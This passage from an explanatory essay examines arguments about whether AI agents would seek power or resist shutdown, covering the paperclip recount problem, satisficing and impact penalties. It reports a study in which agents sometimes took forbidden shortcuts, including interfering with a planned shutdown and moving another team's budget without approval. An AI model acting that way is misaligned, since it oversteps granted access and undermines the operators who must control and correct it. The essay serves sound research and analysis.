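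He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If agents favour whatever offers more states, most should choose Dreamland, and that would be an easy fix for the danger. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all these states are much the same, then counting states doesn't show that it would avoid shutdown either.

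This objection works against arguments that count relabelled states, but not against every version of the thesis. An agent that stays outside Dreamland but can enter later has every option it would have if it entered now, plus others. The agent therefore has more power outside by Tarsney's simplest measure, no matter how many states Dreamland contains.

Another argument for catastrophic pursuit is that it is difficult to give AI systems the right goals. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. Thorstad put this case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He concludes that systems with a good grasp of morality are unlikely to misread their goals so badly. However, what an agent says it would do is weak evidence of what it will do. Turner argues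 that an AI system might know perfectly well what people want and still act on a different objective.

Tarsney's paper responds in part to Thorstad (2024), an earlier version of the argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney agrees that the theorems rest on narrow assumptions, but suggests that if people know nothing about an agent's values, they have no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it. Even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry.

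The two disagree less than this suggests, since Tarsney doesn't claim that real agents will have random goals. Developers choose how to train an agent, and Thorstad objects in his earlier paper that the theorems ignore those choices. The weight the theorems deserve therefore depends on how reliably training rules out goals that conflict with people's interests, which is a question for experiments.

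### A small goal that never ends

Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that giving an agent a small goal may not stop it from seeking unlimited resources. An agent told to make exactly one million paperclips could never be quite certain that it had counted correctly, or that it hadn't imagined making them. If its only goal is to have the highest possible chance of having succeeded, it should always check again, and build more computers to check with.

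The agent never has a reason to stop recounting unless each recount uses something it values, such as tokens. Suppose it starts with a 1% doubt, each recount removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and it can correct any mistake it finds. If the finished job is worth a million tokens, the first recount is worth 9,000 tokens, the second 900 and the third 90. If each recount takes 100 tokens, the agent should stop after two. A job worth ten times as much justifies only one more recount.

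The expense of gathering more resources will restrain an agent only if its goal takes that expense into account. An agent whose only goal is to be sure of its paperclips won't stop because its operator faces a large bill. A developer could therefore make the goal penalize the tokens, time and materials the agent uses, but the agent would still disregard its use of anything the goal left out.

Deadlines can also discourage an agent from gathering resources. J. Dmitri Gallow, a philosopher, gives the example of an agent that has to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources first would only delay the milk. After delivering it, though, the agent might still want to check that it succeeded, because it could go back to the shop if it had failed. If the milk has to arrive within ten minutes, nothing the agent learns after that can change the result. The deadline doesn't restrain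 what the agent does during those ten minutes, but it leaves no time for large investments.

An agent with a repeated goal can lose the chance to meet it in the future. If it has to make ten million paperclips every year, seizing the Earth's resources to recount this year's batch could provoke people into shutting it down and ending production. After a few thousand recounts, that risk is surely greater than the risk of a counting error. The risk deters the agent only while people could plausibly succeed in shutting it down.

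Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could *satisfice*, or accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A paperclip maker that accepts 99% certainty that it has made enough paperclips could stop after counting them once. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that building a second, more powerful agent to pursue the goal would also be good enough. A satisficing agent doesn't have to gather more resources than it needs to meet its threshold, but it has no reason to avoid doing so unless its goal includes a penalty for using them.

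Other values can give an agent a reason to hold back. An agent with several aims has less time for the others whenever it rechecks whether it has achieved one, and an agent that cares about wildlife won't want to cover forests with computers. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares's result implies that these values protect something only if the agent would lose more by damaging it than it would gain elsewhere.

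Turner's thesis describes a more direct method, *attainable utility preservation*. The agent is rewarded for the task but penalized whenever an action changes its ability to achieve a range of other goals. Gaining a lot of power would change that ability, so the agent would be penalized for it. In small simulated worlds, the penalty made agents more cautious even when the other goals were random. The method reduces an agent's impact, but Turner doesn't present it as a reliable way to prevent power-seeking.

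### What current models do

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) measured how often AI agents break rules to get something useful for a task. They gave ten models seven realistic computer jobs, such as keeping a cloud service within its budget. Each job had an approved procedure and a shortcut, which in most versions broke the rules. Some shortcuts involved taking others' resources, and some involved interfering with a planned shutdown.

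The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, took it about 17% of the time and accounted for two-thirds of the cases. The other eight averaged 2.2%, and two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, never took it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since.

The rate depended heavily on whether the shortcut was useful or necessary.

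| Version of the job | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure works | 1.9% |
| Shortcut forbidden, approved procedure blocked | 17.6% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |

Telling the agents that success was critical made no difference. In 74 of the 83 cases that a later review confirmed, the agent tried the approved procedure first. In 69, it opened a document with the relevant rules before breaking them. This is some evidence for Turner's point that knowing what people want isn't enough.

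This pattern fits agents that take what a task seems to require. It isn't evidence that agents with very different final goals converge on the same behaviour, since every agent was doing a job a user had given it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also found no direct evidence of coherent strategic planning against users.

The experiment distinguishes between taking resources a job needs and taking resources that don't help with it, but it can't detect an agent that takes more than it needs, because it records only whether the agent took the shortcut. In one run, GLM-5.1 was 500 credits short and moved exactly 500 from another team's budget without the required approval. Taking 5,000 would have counted the same. GPT-5.5, facing the same shortfall, reported it and left the job unfinished. To find out whether agents gather more resources than their task needs, researchers would have to vary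 the size of the job and let agents choose how much to take.
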